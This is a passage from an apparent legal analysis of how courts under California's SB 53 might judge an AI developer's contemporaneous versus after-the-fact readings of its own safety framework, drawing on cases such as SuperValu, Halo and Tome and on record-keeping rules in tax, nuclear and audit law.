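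The law on employee benefit plans comes closer to excluding late arguments entirely. Federal law requires a plan's administrator to give specific reasons when it denies a claim, and some courts refuse to consider reasons that the denial letter left out. In *Harlick v. Blue Shield of California* (2012), an insurer refused to pay for residential treatment of anorexia, saying that the plan did not cover residential care. When that reason failed in court, the insurer argued that the treatment had not been medically necessary. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to consider the new argument and held that the insurer had to pay. Other courts have been more lenient. In *Juliano v. Health Maintenance Organization of New Jersey* (2000), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, let an insurer dispute medical necessity even though its denial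 notices had not mentioned it, because the patients had to prove necessity to recover. In *Glista v. Unum Life Insurance Co.* (2004), the First Circuit held an insurer to its original reason but declined to adopt a fixed rule. *Harlick* shows that a court will sometimes make a private company pay because it gave its reason too late, without letting it reconsider the claim. But the insurer had a legal duty to explain its decision to a patient who needed the explanation to appeal, whereas SB 53 does not require a developer to explain its readings to anyone.

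### What a party believed when it acted

Many laws punish a violation only if the violator acted knowingly or recklessly. A court applying such a law must decide what the text required, and then what the defendant thought it required. Three Supreme Court decisions deal with defendants who were or may have been wrong about the law but could point to a reasonable argument that they were right.

*Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007) was about the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires an insurer to notify a customer when it increases a charge because of a credit report. Safeco sent no notices to new customers because it thought an insurer could not "increase" a rate it had never charged them before. The Supreme Court rejected this reading. But customers who could not show a loss could recover damages only for a willful violation, which the Court took to include a reckless one.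 Justice David Souter held that Safeco had not been reckless, because its reading had some basis in the statute's words and no appeals court or federal agency had given authoritative guidance against it. In a footnote, Souter added that a company that follows a reasonable reading is not a knowing or reckless violator, whatever it privately intended.

Safeco had held the reading it defended, so the case did not test a reading that lawyers devised later. The footnote still encouraged defendants to argue that any reasonable reading would protect them, even one that nobody at their company had thought of at the time.

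*Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016) dealt with late defenses more directly. A judge may increase the damages for patent infringement up to three times the actual loss. Halo wrote to Pulse in 2002, offering to license its patents on electronic components. An engineer at Pulse concluded that the patents were invalid, and Pulse kept selling its products. A jury found that Pulse had infringed and that it was highly probable the infringement was willful. The trial judge still refused to increase the damages, because Pulse's lawyers had presented a reasonable defense at trial. Under the test courts then used, such a defense ruled out increased damages even if the infringer had not known of it when it infringed.

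Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected that test because it let a deliberate infringer escape if its attorney was ingenious. He wrote that culpability generally depends on what a person knew when they acted. Pulse had cited *Safeco*, but Roberts found nothing in that case to suggest that courts should consider facts that a defendant "neither knew nor had reason to know at the time he acted". The words "reason to know" leave some room for an objective standard, because a defendant may be responsible for what it should have found out.

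### The SuperValu case

The False Claims Act punishes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim to the federal government, and lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. In two such suits, the plaintiffs accused the pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid, which often limit what they pay for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price to the public. They said the chains had offered discount programs for years but reported their higher retail prices to the government. The plaintiffs had evidence that the companies believed their discounted prices were the usual and customary ones, and had tried to keep regulators and contractors from finding out about those prices.

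The trial court held that SuperValu's discounted prices were its usual and customary prices, so its claims were false. But it ruled for the company without a trial because it found that SuperValu could not have acted knowingly. St. Eve (2021), in *Michael Yarberry v. Supervalu Incorporated*, affirmed that ruling for the Seventh Circuit by extending *Safeco* to the False Claims Act. Under this approach, a company whose conduct fit a reasonable reading of an ambiguous phrase could not have known that its claims were false, even if it thought they were. Judge David Hamilton dissented, warning that this would protect fraudsters whose lawyers could later come up with a passable excuse. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) similarly argued to the Supreme Court that the defendant's state of mind when it made its claims was decisive, and that a rationale devised later could not cancel it.

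In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that whether a defendant "knowingly" submitted a false claim under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant itself thought. The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A defendant with actual knowledge is aware that the claim is false. A deliberately ignorant defendant is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and avoids checking. A reckless defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that courts should examine what the defendant knew when it made its claim, not "post hoc interpretations that might have rendered their claims accurate". Troutman Pepper (2023) highlighted this passage for defense lawyers.

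The companies argued that the phrase was too ambiguous for anyone to know its meaning. Thomas compared it to a road sign that tells drivers to keep to reasonable speeds. A driver may not know from the sign alone how fast is too fast. But suppose a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable. If the officer later stops that driver for speeding, the driver would be "hard pressed" to argue that someone else might have thought the sign allowed 80, according to the passage quoted in BenefitsPRO's *Whistleblower attorneys hail high court ruling in drug reimbursement case* (2023). The plaintiffs said that the pharmacies had likewise received notices explaining that the phrase meant their discounted prices, and had understood those notices.

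Thomas acknowledged that a company could make an honest mistake about the phrase. He objected that the Seventh Circuit had not found that these companies made one, and had instead treated their beliefs as irrelevant because other people might have made such a mistake. He also wrote that *Safeco* interpreted a different statute with a different standard of fault, and that even *Safeco* had not created a purely objective safe harbor.

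The companies also argued that misstating the law is not fraud. Thomas assumed that some version of this rule might apply but thought it did not help them. They had told the government what their "usual and customary" prices were, which implied facts about those prices, rather than what the phrase means.

Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025) reports that the case then went to trial on February 11, 2025, and that the judge told the jury it could find SuperValu liable only if the plaintiffs proved both knowledge and damage to the government. On March 5, the jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that the government had lost nothing, so SuperValu won. Miller & Chevalier's *Jury Verdict in SuperValu Case Shows Risks to Defendants* still treats the verdict as a warning to companies, because a jury was willing to find that a defendant had known its claims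 were false. The judge later denied the plaintiffs a new trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers’ Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025). Both sides appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending when the Chamber filed a brief supporting SuperValu in March 2026.

The quality of a reading still matters after *SuperValu*. If the words plainly forbid something, a company will struggle to convince a jury that it believed otherwise. How far courts can take that inference is disputed. In a brief asking the Supreme Court to hear its case, Eli Lilly (2026) complained that the Seventh Circuit had treated merely following a rejected reading as "highly probative circumstantial evidence" of a guilty mind. Lilly said that much of its industry had followed the same reading and that the responsible agency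 had never rejected it. This is the losing side's account, but the worry is reasonable, because a court that infers dishonesty only from finding a reading wrong is no longer examining what the company believed.

### Whether breaking a framework requires fault

All three decisions concern people whose liability or punishment depended on fault. They would help or hurt an AI developer only where its beliefs matter under SB 53, and its beliefs may not matter if it has broken its framework. The California Legislature made a developer liable for a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without adding "knowingly", "willfully" or "recklessly". The Legislature did include a good-faith exception for public statements, and a court would probably infer that it did not want one for breaches of the framework.

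In *Naranjo v. Spectrum Security Services* (2024), California's Supreme Court held that an employer owed no penalty for inaccurate wage statements if it reasonably and in good faith believed they were accurate. That holding depended on the wage law's wording, which penalized only a "knowing and intentional" failure, but SB 53 has no such phrase for breaches of a framework.

A developer would have a weak argument that it violates the act only if it was careless in reading or applying its framework. The argument would rest on the act's opening findings, where the Legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But a general finding about how to achieve safety seldom adds a condition to a specific duty. The Legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally, which favors the state.

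If no fault is necessary, the court's finding on Tarn's release depends only on what the sentence about outside tests means. Tarn's May memo would then be no excuse, however sincere it was, because the sentence requires a test, not the committee's judgment. The August "limited preview" argument could still defeat the charge if it was correct. *SuperValu* would not prevent Tarn from making that argument, because the Court was considering what the pharmacies knew and had no reason to restrict arguments about whether their claims were false.

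### The exception for honest statements

The ban on misleading statements has an exception that requires both good faith and reasonableness, so the developer's belief matters. *SuperValu* is a good guide to good faith because the pharmacies' liability also depended on what they honestly believed at the time. The reasonableness requirement is closer to *Safeco*, but a developer cannot win just by finding a reading that another company might have held.

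Tarn would need the exception for its system card only if the framework required a new test, because otherwise its claim of compliance was true. If Tarn did need the exception, the May memo would help to show good faith, but the August argument would not.

A late reading might still help a little to show that a belief was reasonable. If Tarn's lawyers noticed in August that another passage of the framework treats a test of the filter as valid for later models, the passage would help show that the committee's belief was reasonable, because it already existed in May, even though the committee had overlooked it. But the passage could not show that the committee held the belief.

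OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates a safer way to make such a statement. OpenAI published its reading of the disputed row and acknowledged that the words could suggest something else. Readers could therefore see what its claim of compliance assumed, which makes the claim less likely to mislead them. But the acknowledgment also proves that OpenAI knew about the stricter reading before the release. Under the definitions in *SuperValu*, a company is reckless if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is wrong. SB 53 does not use those definitions, and knowing about a rival reading is very different from believing that it is probably correct.

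An accusation can change how courts treat a developer's later statements. The pharmacies' case was weaker because they had received notices about what "usual and customary" meant. A complaint from an advocacy group carries less authority than a notice from the body that pays the claims, and a developer may honestly disagree with the complaint. Still, a developer that receives a detailed complaint and repeats its claim of compliance without trying to check it risks looking deliberately ignorant.

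### Belief and the size of the penalty

Even if a developer's belief cannot excuse a breach, it may reduce the penalty. The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and has no minimum, but the California Legislature did not say whether severity includes the developer's blameworthiness or only the danger the breach created. A breach that exposed the public to a serious attack can be severe even if everyone involved acted honestly. But people ordinarily regard a deliberate breach as worse than an accidental one, and a court could reasonably do the same.

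*Halo* is the most useful of the three decisions here. The provision on increased patent damages gave judges discretion without mentioning any mental state, and the Court held that they should use that discretion mainly against people whose conduct was culpable when they acted. A California judge who must choose an amount between nothing and $1 million could take the same approach.

The state constitution's ban on excessive fines supports this approach. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), the California Supreme Court treated the defendant's culpability as a factor in deciding whether a civil penalty is excessive. But ability to pay is also a factor, so a single penalty of $1 million would rarely be excessive for a company with revenue above $500 million. Culpability would matter more in a case with many violations.

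If a court decided that Tarn's framework required a new outside test, the committee's belief on May 20 would probably affect the outcome as follows.

| What the committee thought | The release | The system card's claim that Tarn followed its framework |
|---|---|---|
| The old test was enough | A violation, with a good argument for a small penalty | No violation if the belief was also reasonable |
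| The framework required a new test | A violation, with a good argument for a large penalty | A violation, even if lawyers later find a reasonable reading that allowed the release |
| Nobody considered the question | A violation, with a penalty that depends on how careless this was | Probably a violation, because Tarn had no basis for its claim |

### Fair notice

A developer could object that if the text really was open to two readings and its conduct fitted one of them, the state should not punish it just because a judge later preferred the other. The Constitution supports this objection because due process requires the government to give people fair warning of what the law forbids. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals, but set aside a fine because the company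 could not have discovered that interpretation from the rules.

A late reading is most useful in support of this objection, because the objection does not depend on when the developer thought of the reading. Fair warning depends on what a careful reader could have learned from the text. An ambiguity that Tarn's lawyers first noticed in August was already there in May, so the framework may have given poor warning whether or not the committee saw the problem. Souter showed the same concern in *Safeco*, where he was unwilling to call a company reckless for following a reasonable reading that no authority had rejected.

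But General Electric was interpreting a regulation that the government had written. A developer can amend its own framework or ask its drafters what they meant, and no company can do either with a federal regulation. Tarn was therefore responsible for any lack of clear warning in the sentence it wrote.

Actual knowledge also weakens the objection. The driver in Thomas's example cannot complain about a vague sign after an officer has explained it, and a committee that understood its framework to require a new test cannot complain that the wording failed to warn it. A company's beliefs are therefore relevant to fairness as well as to fault. The case is harder if the drafters expected a new test but the committee approved the release without knowing this, since the company arguably had the warning in its own files.

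The *Safeco* rule would also protect AI developers far more than it protected insurers. Souter relied partly on the lack of guidance from courts and agencies. Such guidance usually accumulates over time for a federal statute, but each framework belongs to one company, few disputes about it will reach a judge, and the company can amend the disputed sentence before one does. If a reasonable reading were a complete defense whenever guidance was lacking, a developer could keep that defense indefinitely by writing vaguely.

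The objection is strongest for a developer that honestly held a reasonable reading, acted on it and had no warning of the state's view. Because SB 53 has no minimum penalty, a court could find a violation, explain what the sentence requires, and order a token payment. That would settle the meaning for the next release without treating an honest developer as dishonest. Someone could still object that the finding itself is unfair, and it could seriously damage the developer's reputation. If the two readings were equally plausible, a court might instead hold that the state had failed to prove a breach, unless it borrowed the contract rule that ambiguous wording is read against its author.

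OpenAI would have a better fair-notice argument about the disputed row than Tarn would about its "limited preview". An outsider noticed the row's ambiguity ten months before the release, and OpenAI published its reading with the model. But OpenAI had seen the stricter reading by then, and a company that knows its rule can be read two ways can avoid the risk by complying with both readings.

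## What counts as a contemporaneous record

The memo that Tarn's safety committee wrote on May 20 could support a good-faith defense or a smaller penalty, because it shows what the committee believed when it approved the release. Other documents from the same month might show much less. Four questions help to decide whether a document records a contemporaneous reading:

1. When did someone make it?
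2. Who made it?
3. Does it state a reading of the disputed words, or only a conclusion?
4. Did it reach the people who made the decision?

### Date, author, content and reach

The document should date from before the decision or within a few days of it. Minutes that a secretary types up the next morning are still contemporaneous, because they report a discussion that already happened. But the disputed decision may predate the public release, as it may have with OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex.

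The author should be someone with authority to approve the release, or someone reporting what those people decided.

A record that gives only a conclusion, such as "framework requirements met", is not enough. Tarn's memo is better because it identifies the test the committee relied on, but it does not fully settle how the committee read the framework's sentence. The committee may have thought that any test of the filter counts. Or it may have thought only that the two models were so similar that a test on one was as good as a test on the other, which is closer to a judgment of risk than an interpretation of the sentence. A fuller memo would have quoted the sentence, stated what "the safeguards" meant, and explained why the committee rejected the stricter meaning, which would have taken perhaps a paragraph.

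A document also has to reach the people who made the decision. Suppose one of Tarn's lawyers had analyzed the word "deploy" on May 12, concluded that a limited preview was not a deployment, and filed the analysis without showing the committee. Tarn could use the analysis to prove that the argument existed before August, but not to claim that the committee had relied on it. The "limited preview" reading would then be neither litigation-driven nor the reading on which the committee based the release.

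### When a reading becomes litigation-driven

The most workable cut-off is the day the developer learns of a specific allegation that one of its past decisions violated the framework. A reading it first adopts after that day is litigation-driven. The date can be hard to determine because criticism reaches a company in several forms.

Internal dissent before a decision should not count as an accusation. An employee who objected on May 18 that the framework required a new test would be taking part in the decision, and the committee's written answer would probably be the best record it produced, because the objection would have made it address the other reading. If courts treated such objections as accusations, developers would have a reason to discourage them. But if an employee tells management after the release that it broke the framework, and plans to report this to the state, management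 has the same motive to find a defense as it would if the warning came from outside.

A press inquiry counts if it contains the allegation. A reporter who asks why Tarn skipped the outside test has made an allegation, but one who asks how Tarn tests its filters has not. A Fortune reporter asked OpenAI whether the models in the Hugging Face attack met its "Critical" standard, and that question was specific enough to put the company on notice that its reading of the standard would matter.

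A watchdog's complaint will usually be the clearest marker of when the contemporaneous record ends. Tarn's critics complained to the Attorney General on June 18, but if Tarn did not hear about the complaint until June 25, the later date is the cutoff, because the complaint could not have influenced Tarn before then.

The date of the subpoena is too late a cut-off. Tarn received its subpoena 45 days after the complaint, which is more than enough time to write a self-serving memo. In OpenAI's case, about two months passed between the attack and California's subpoena.

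An accident can create the motive before anyone complains. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use a statement its engineer, who died before the trial, had given two days after a collision. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railroad. If hackers had used Tarn's model to shut down a hospital on June 1, a reading Tarn first wrote down on June 2 would deserve similar suspicion. The cut-off should therefore move earlier if the developer learns of an incident that makes an accusation likely.

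A reading can be both contemporaneous and litigation-driven. Suppose Tarn decided in September to offer the model to 300 more customers, and the committee recorded its view that previews are not deployments. That reading would be contemporaneous with the September decision, although Tarn had adopted it under threat of a penalty. It would not be evidence of why the committee approved the release in May.

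### The timing rule in Tome

Federal courts apply a similar cut-off to a witness's earlier statements. In the Supreme Court case *Tome v. United States* (1995), a father appealed his conviction for sexually abusing his daughter. Lathi explains in *Sex Abuse, Accusations of Lies, and Videotaped Testimony* that the accusation had emerged during a custody dispute, and the defense said it was invented to influence that dispute. Prosecutors responded by calling witnesses who repeated what the girl had told them before the trial. Those statements matched her testimony, but she had made them after the alleged motive to lie arose.

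The appeals court had weighed the girl's motive against the value of her statements and concluded that the jury could hear them. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy held that an earlier consistent statement can rebut a charge of recent fabrication or improper motive only if the witness made it before the motive existed. Someone with a reason to lie can repeat a lie, so repetition proves little. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought a statement made after the motive arose could sometimes be good evidence, for instance if the witness made it in circumstances where lying was unlikely. Kennedy accepted that such statements might have some value, but thought balancing motive against value in each case would make trials too unpredictable.

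The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, divides the rule into four requirements. The witness must testify and face cross-examination, the other side must have suggested that the testimony was fabricated or improperly motivated, the earlier statement must be consistent with the testimony, and it must predate the supposed motive. California's Evidence Code contains the same timing condition, so the rule could matter in a lawsuit under SB 53. If the chair of Tarn's safety committee testified that the committee had always thought the autumn test was enough, and the state suggested that lawyers had supplied this story after the complaint, Tarn could answer with the May 20 memo but not with a memo from September.

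Whether the memo can rebut the state's charge under *Tome* depends on which motive the state alleges. If the state claims that Tarn invented its reading to avoid a penalty, the motive arose in June, after the memo was written. But the state might argue that the committee misread the framework in May because a competitor was about to launch. That commercial motive existed before the memo, so the memo could not rebut the charge. Only a record that predates the motive would help, such as a January email in which a drafter explained that one test of a filter would cover later models.

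A developer can therefore prove that it did not invent a reading for a lawsuit and still be accused of stretching the text to meet a launch date. *Tome* also restricts only the evidence that can support a witness, so Tarn's lawyers could still argue from the framework's wording that a limited preview is not a deployment.

### Tax: documents that exist when the return is filed

Tax law gives companies a strong incentive to write down their reasoning early. The Treasury explained in a 1994 preamble that when two companies in the same group trade with each other, the price they choose can change the group's total tax but not its total profit. US law therefore requires them to use the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can adjust a company's income if it thinks the price was wrong.

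A large enough adjustment to a company's income brings a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent in gross cases. Under the IRS's *Transactions between persons described in section 482* (2002), the 20 percent penalty applies when the net adjustment exceeds $5 million or 10 percent of gross receipts, whichever is less. If the IRS adds $10 million to the income of a company with $200 million in gross receipts, the company owes another $2.1 million in tax at the 21 percent corporate rate, plus a penalty of $420,000.

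The company can avoid the penalty, though not the tax, if it reasonably concluded that its pricing method gave the most reliable result and has documents to prove it. The documents must describe the method, explain why the company chose it, and describe the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Nearly all of these documents must exist when the company files its return, and the company must hand them over within 30 days of a request. The IRS can excuse a minor or inadvertent omission if the company made a good-faith effort and corrects it promptly.

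If the documents are missing, the company loses its protection from this penalty, even if its reasoning was sensible. It can still use analysis it produced years later to argue that the price was correct. If that argument succeeds, there is no unpaid tax to penalize.

The same regulation has a cut-off much like the one proposed here for AI developers. A company that corrects its prices on an amended return gets credit only if it files before the IRS has contacted it about the original return. A company can rely on a study from an earlier year only if the relevant facts have not changed or someone has updated the study. That condition would have helped Tarn's committee, which relied on an old test without recording why the change of model made no difference.

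### Nuclear power: why a change needs no permission

A nuclear plant operator often has to decide for itself whether a rule requires it to ask permission. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (2026) (10 CFR 50.59), an operator can change its plant without a license amendment only if the change meets none of eight criteria. For example, it needs an amendment if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident it has already analyzed, or could cause a new type of accident.

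An operator that goes ahead without an amendment must keep a written evaluation explaining why it concluded that it did not need one. At least every 24 months, it must also send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. It must keep records of plant changes until the license ends and records of procedure changes for five years.

This is probably the closest existing model for a safety framework, because a company applies general wording to its own project and may decide that a burdensome requirement does not apply. OpenAI did much the same when it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards against misalignment. A similar duty would have required OpenAI to write down its reasons for that conclusion and send a summary to a regulator, even if no one had complained.

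The regulation's weak point is that it sets no explicit deadline for writing the evaluation, although the operator must obtain any necessary amendment before it makes the change and so has to decide by then whether it needs one. A regulator might not see a summary for two years. The section also sets no specific penalty for a missing evaluation, but keeping one is a separate duty, so an operator without one has broken the rule even if the change was harmless.

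On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed letting operators use probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate the likelihood of accidents, to show that an increase is no more than minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency hoped to review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a separate rule finalized in October as the NRC's first major reactor change under the same executive order, so the proposal was still pending then. The proposal would change how operators justify their conclusions, but they would still have to reach and defend them.

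### Auditing: late additions with a date and a reason

The most detailed of these rules about late records apply to auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires them to finish their procedures and gather enough evidence before they release a report. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* then gives them 14 days to assemble the final file, a limit the PCAOB (2024) shortened from 45 days. Bramwell reported in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the change leaves less time to alter the file improperly. The shorter limit already applies to the largest firms, and applies to the others for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

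The file must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand the conclusions. It must also include important information that contradicts those conclusions. A team member who disagrees with the outcome should record the disagreement. The firm keeps the file for seven years.

After the 14 days, auditors can add to the file but cannot remove anything. Each addition must carry its date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. If Tarn had worked under this rule, its file on the May 24 release would have closed on June 7. The committee could still have added a note on June 20 about the meaning of "deploy", but it would have had to state that a complaint was the reason.

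If an auditor later discovers that the file does not show whether someone did a necessary piece of work, the auditor must use other persuasive evidence to prove that the work was done. An oral explanation is not enough by itself, though it can clarify other written evidence. If the auditor cannot prove that the work was done, the auditor must follow a separate PCAOB standard for deficient audits. A missing record therefore does not by itself establish that nobody did the work.

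### What California and New York already collect

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to produce several documents about their models. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains most of New York's duties, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the rest. California has close equivalents of the four in this table.

| Record | When the developer makes it | Who receives it | What it could show about a reading |
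|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, often part of a system card | Before or at deployment | The public | A reading, if the developer chooses to explain one |
| Justification for a material change to the framework | Within 30 days of the change | The public | The drafting-time reading of the new text |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | A state office, in confidence | Mostly judgments of risk |
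| Unredacted information behind a published document | Kept for five years | Nobody, unless someone obtains it | Only what the developer had already written |

The transparency report is the most promising. It must summarize the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. A developer cannot easily list those steps without revealing something about what it thought the requirements were. If Tarn had written in its system card that an outside evaluator tested the filter in the autumn of 2026 on an earlier model, a reader could have worked out how Tarn read the sentence about testing. But Tarn could satisfy the duty with a vaguer summary, such as "an outside evaluator tested our safeguards", which would hide the disputed point. The report also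 comes out at deployment, which may be weeks after the committee made its decision.

A developer's reasons for changing its framework would help with later disputes about the new wording. They might also show what the developer thought the old wording meant, especially if it calls the change a clarification. That evidence needs care if the change follows an accusation, because the developer then has the same motive as its lawyers to describe the old text favorably.

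The quarterly summaries cover internal use before a release, which public documents often omit. A summary sent to the state during that period would have a date the developer could not later change, and New York's office must consider passing such summaries to the Attorney General where appropriate. But the developer only has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. It could report that a model showed little sign of sabotaging research without mentioning whether the framework required extra safeguards.

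The five-year retention duty covers only information that a developer redacted from a document it published under the act. It does not require the developer to write or keep minutes of its committee's meetings.

These gaps follow from the purpose of the laws. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform future policy, and a record of how a company interprets its own framework is not that kind of evidence. A developer could close the gap without new legislation. Tarn, for example, could promise in its framework's section on internal governance to record its interpretation of any ambiguous requirement before each release. Breaking that promise would itself be a violation.

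### Model reports under the EU code

European law comes closer to requiring an explanation of the decision itself. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could fine them for breaches from August 2, 2026. Providers can use the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

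Signatories with the most capable models write a safety framework and then a "Model Report" for each of those models. They must send the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. In some cases, they can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. They must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. They must also describe how they decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' views informed the decision.

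A developer explaining how it reached a decision is more likely to mention a disputed requirement than one that is only summarizing test results. If OpenAI had explained in such a report that a model could go ahead without safeguards against misalignment because it lacked long-range autonomy, the AI Office would have had a dated record of how OpenAI read its framework and judged the risk. But the code does not expressly require a developer to identify ambiguous words in its framework or explain how it resolved them. Tarn could justify the risk of its release by citing the filter's good results and never mention whether the framework required a new test. The report is also addressed to the AI Office, so researchers and American officials may never see it.

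### Outside evaluators as witnesses

Someone outside the company could confirm that a reading existed on a certain date. AI developers began giving outsiders enough access for this in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

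OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Neither company announced that evaluators would record how it interprets its framework, but either could easily add this. Before approving a release, the safety committee could send an evaluator a page that quotes the ambiguous sentence, states the committee's reading and names the alternative it rejected. The evaluator would keep a dated copy and, in a later dispute, could testify to when the page arrived and what it contained. An evaluator who attended the committee's meeting could also confirm that the members discussed the reading. That would be better evidence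 that they knew of it than a document in a file.

An evaluator could not vouch for much beyond that. Receiving a page proves that the company had written down a reading, but the company may have had a different reason for its decision. Evaluators are mostly experts in how models behave, and their view of what a sentence means deserves no more weight than another careful reader's. An evaluator hired to study a model's behavior may also never see the committee's papers. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is limited because examiners work for the government, while METR is a private organization whose access depends on the company's continued agreement. METR might hesitate to give evidence that could end the relationship, although its November criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that it will contradict a company in public.

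The restrictions on publication would matter less here than they do for technical findings. Delaying publication does not change the date on the evaluator's copy, and a developer would struggle to explain why its interpretation of a public document was confidential.

An evaluator's criticism could also set the cut-off after which a new reading counts as litigation-driven. If METR told a developer after a release that the developer had skipped a test its framework required, that would be a specific and well-informed accusation, and any new reading the developer adopted in response would come after the cut-off. If METR made the same comment before the release, it would count as dissent, and the developer's reply would become part of the contemporaneous record.

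## How a rationalization made after the fact can be detected

Many disputes will reach court without an evaluator's dated copy or a clear memo. The developer's witnesses then have to explain from memory how they interpreted the framework, and an investigator has to decide whether that interpretation guided the original decision or came later. People can be sincere about their past reasoning and still be wrong, so checking whether witnesses are lying is not enough.

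### Why sincerity is no safeguard

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment of how likely it was. He gave five groups the same short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He did not tell one group the ending, and told each of the others that a different outcome had occurred. People who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57 percent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, but their estimates for the outcome they had been told were still too high.

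People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them without warning to recall their answers. When students thought an event had happened, they tended to remember predicting it more confidently than they had. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and again found a clear effect.

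These experiments concerned the likelihood of events, but a safety committee could make a similar mistake about the meaning of a text. After the committee at Tarn, the hypothetical developer, has heard its lawyers argue that a sale to 200 customers was a "limited preview", some members may honestly remember having thought so in May. Hindsight can also mislead accusers. If hackers later used Tarn's model to shut down a hospital, an investigator might wrongly think the need for a new outside test had been obvious all along.

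Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people will explain choices they did not make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. On three trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 percent of these trials, or at most 26 percent counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something. The others usually gave reasons for choosing the wrong face, sometimes mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had picked did not have. Their explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices.

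Hall and colleagues (2012) later ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on a survey that 160 people had just completed, and 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversals. Many then argued for the opposite of the view they had marked a few minutes earlier.

A release decision is more memorable than a choice between two strangers' faces, and several people take part in it, so the rate of error may be much lower. But a witness in a lawsuit is recalling events from months or years ago, with a strong motive to remember them favorably. Careful questioning may help. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but had an interviewer guide some participants step by step through how they had chosen. Those participants detected about 80 percent of the swaps. An investigator might ask a committee member which documents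 the committee had and who raised the disputed sentence, before asking what the member thought it meant.

### Explanations that change

Courts become suspicious when a party gives different reasons at different times, because someone who acted for a particular reason should usually be able to give the same reason later. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck & Co.* (2001), a federal appeals court held that an employer's changing justifications for not hiring a man were in themselves evidence of pretext, a stated reason that conceals the real one.

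An investigator could check whether a developer has given its staff, the public, outside evaluators and the state the same account of its reading of its safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI gave a reporter the same reading it had published five days earlier in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card.

A change of legal argument is weaker evidence of rationalization than a change in testimony. Defendants can ordinarily raise several defenses, even inconsistent ones, and Tarn's lawyers could argue that the release was not a deployment without making any claim about what the committee thought. But if they said the committee had approved the release because it was not a deployment, they would contradict the memo of May 20, in which the committee gave a different reason, that an earlier outside test was enough.

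### Foster v. Chatman: similar cases and private notes

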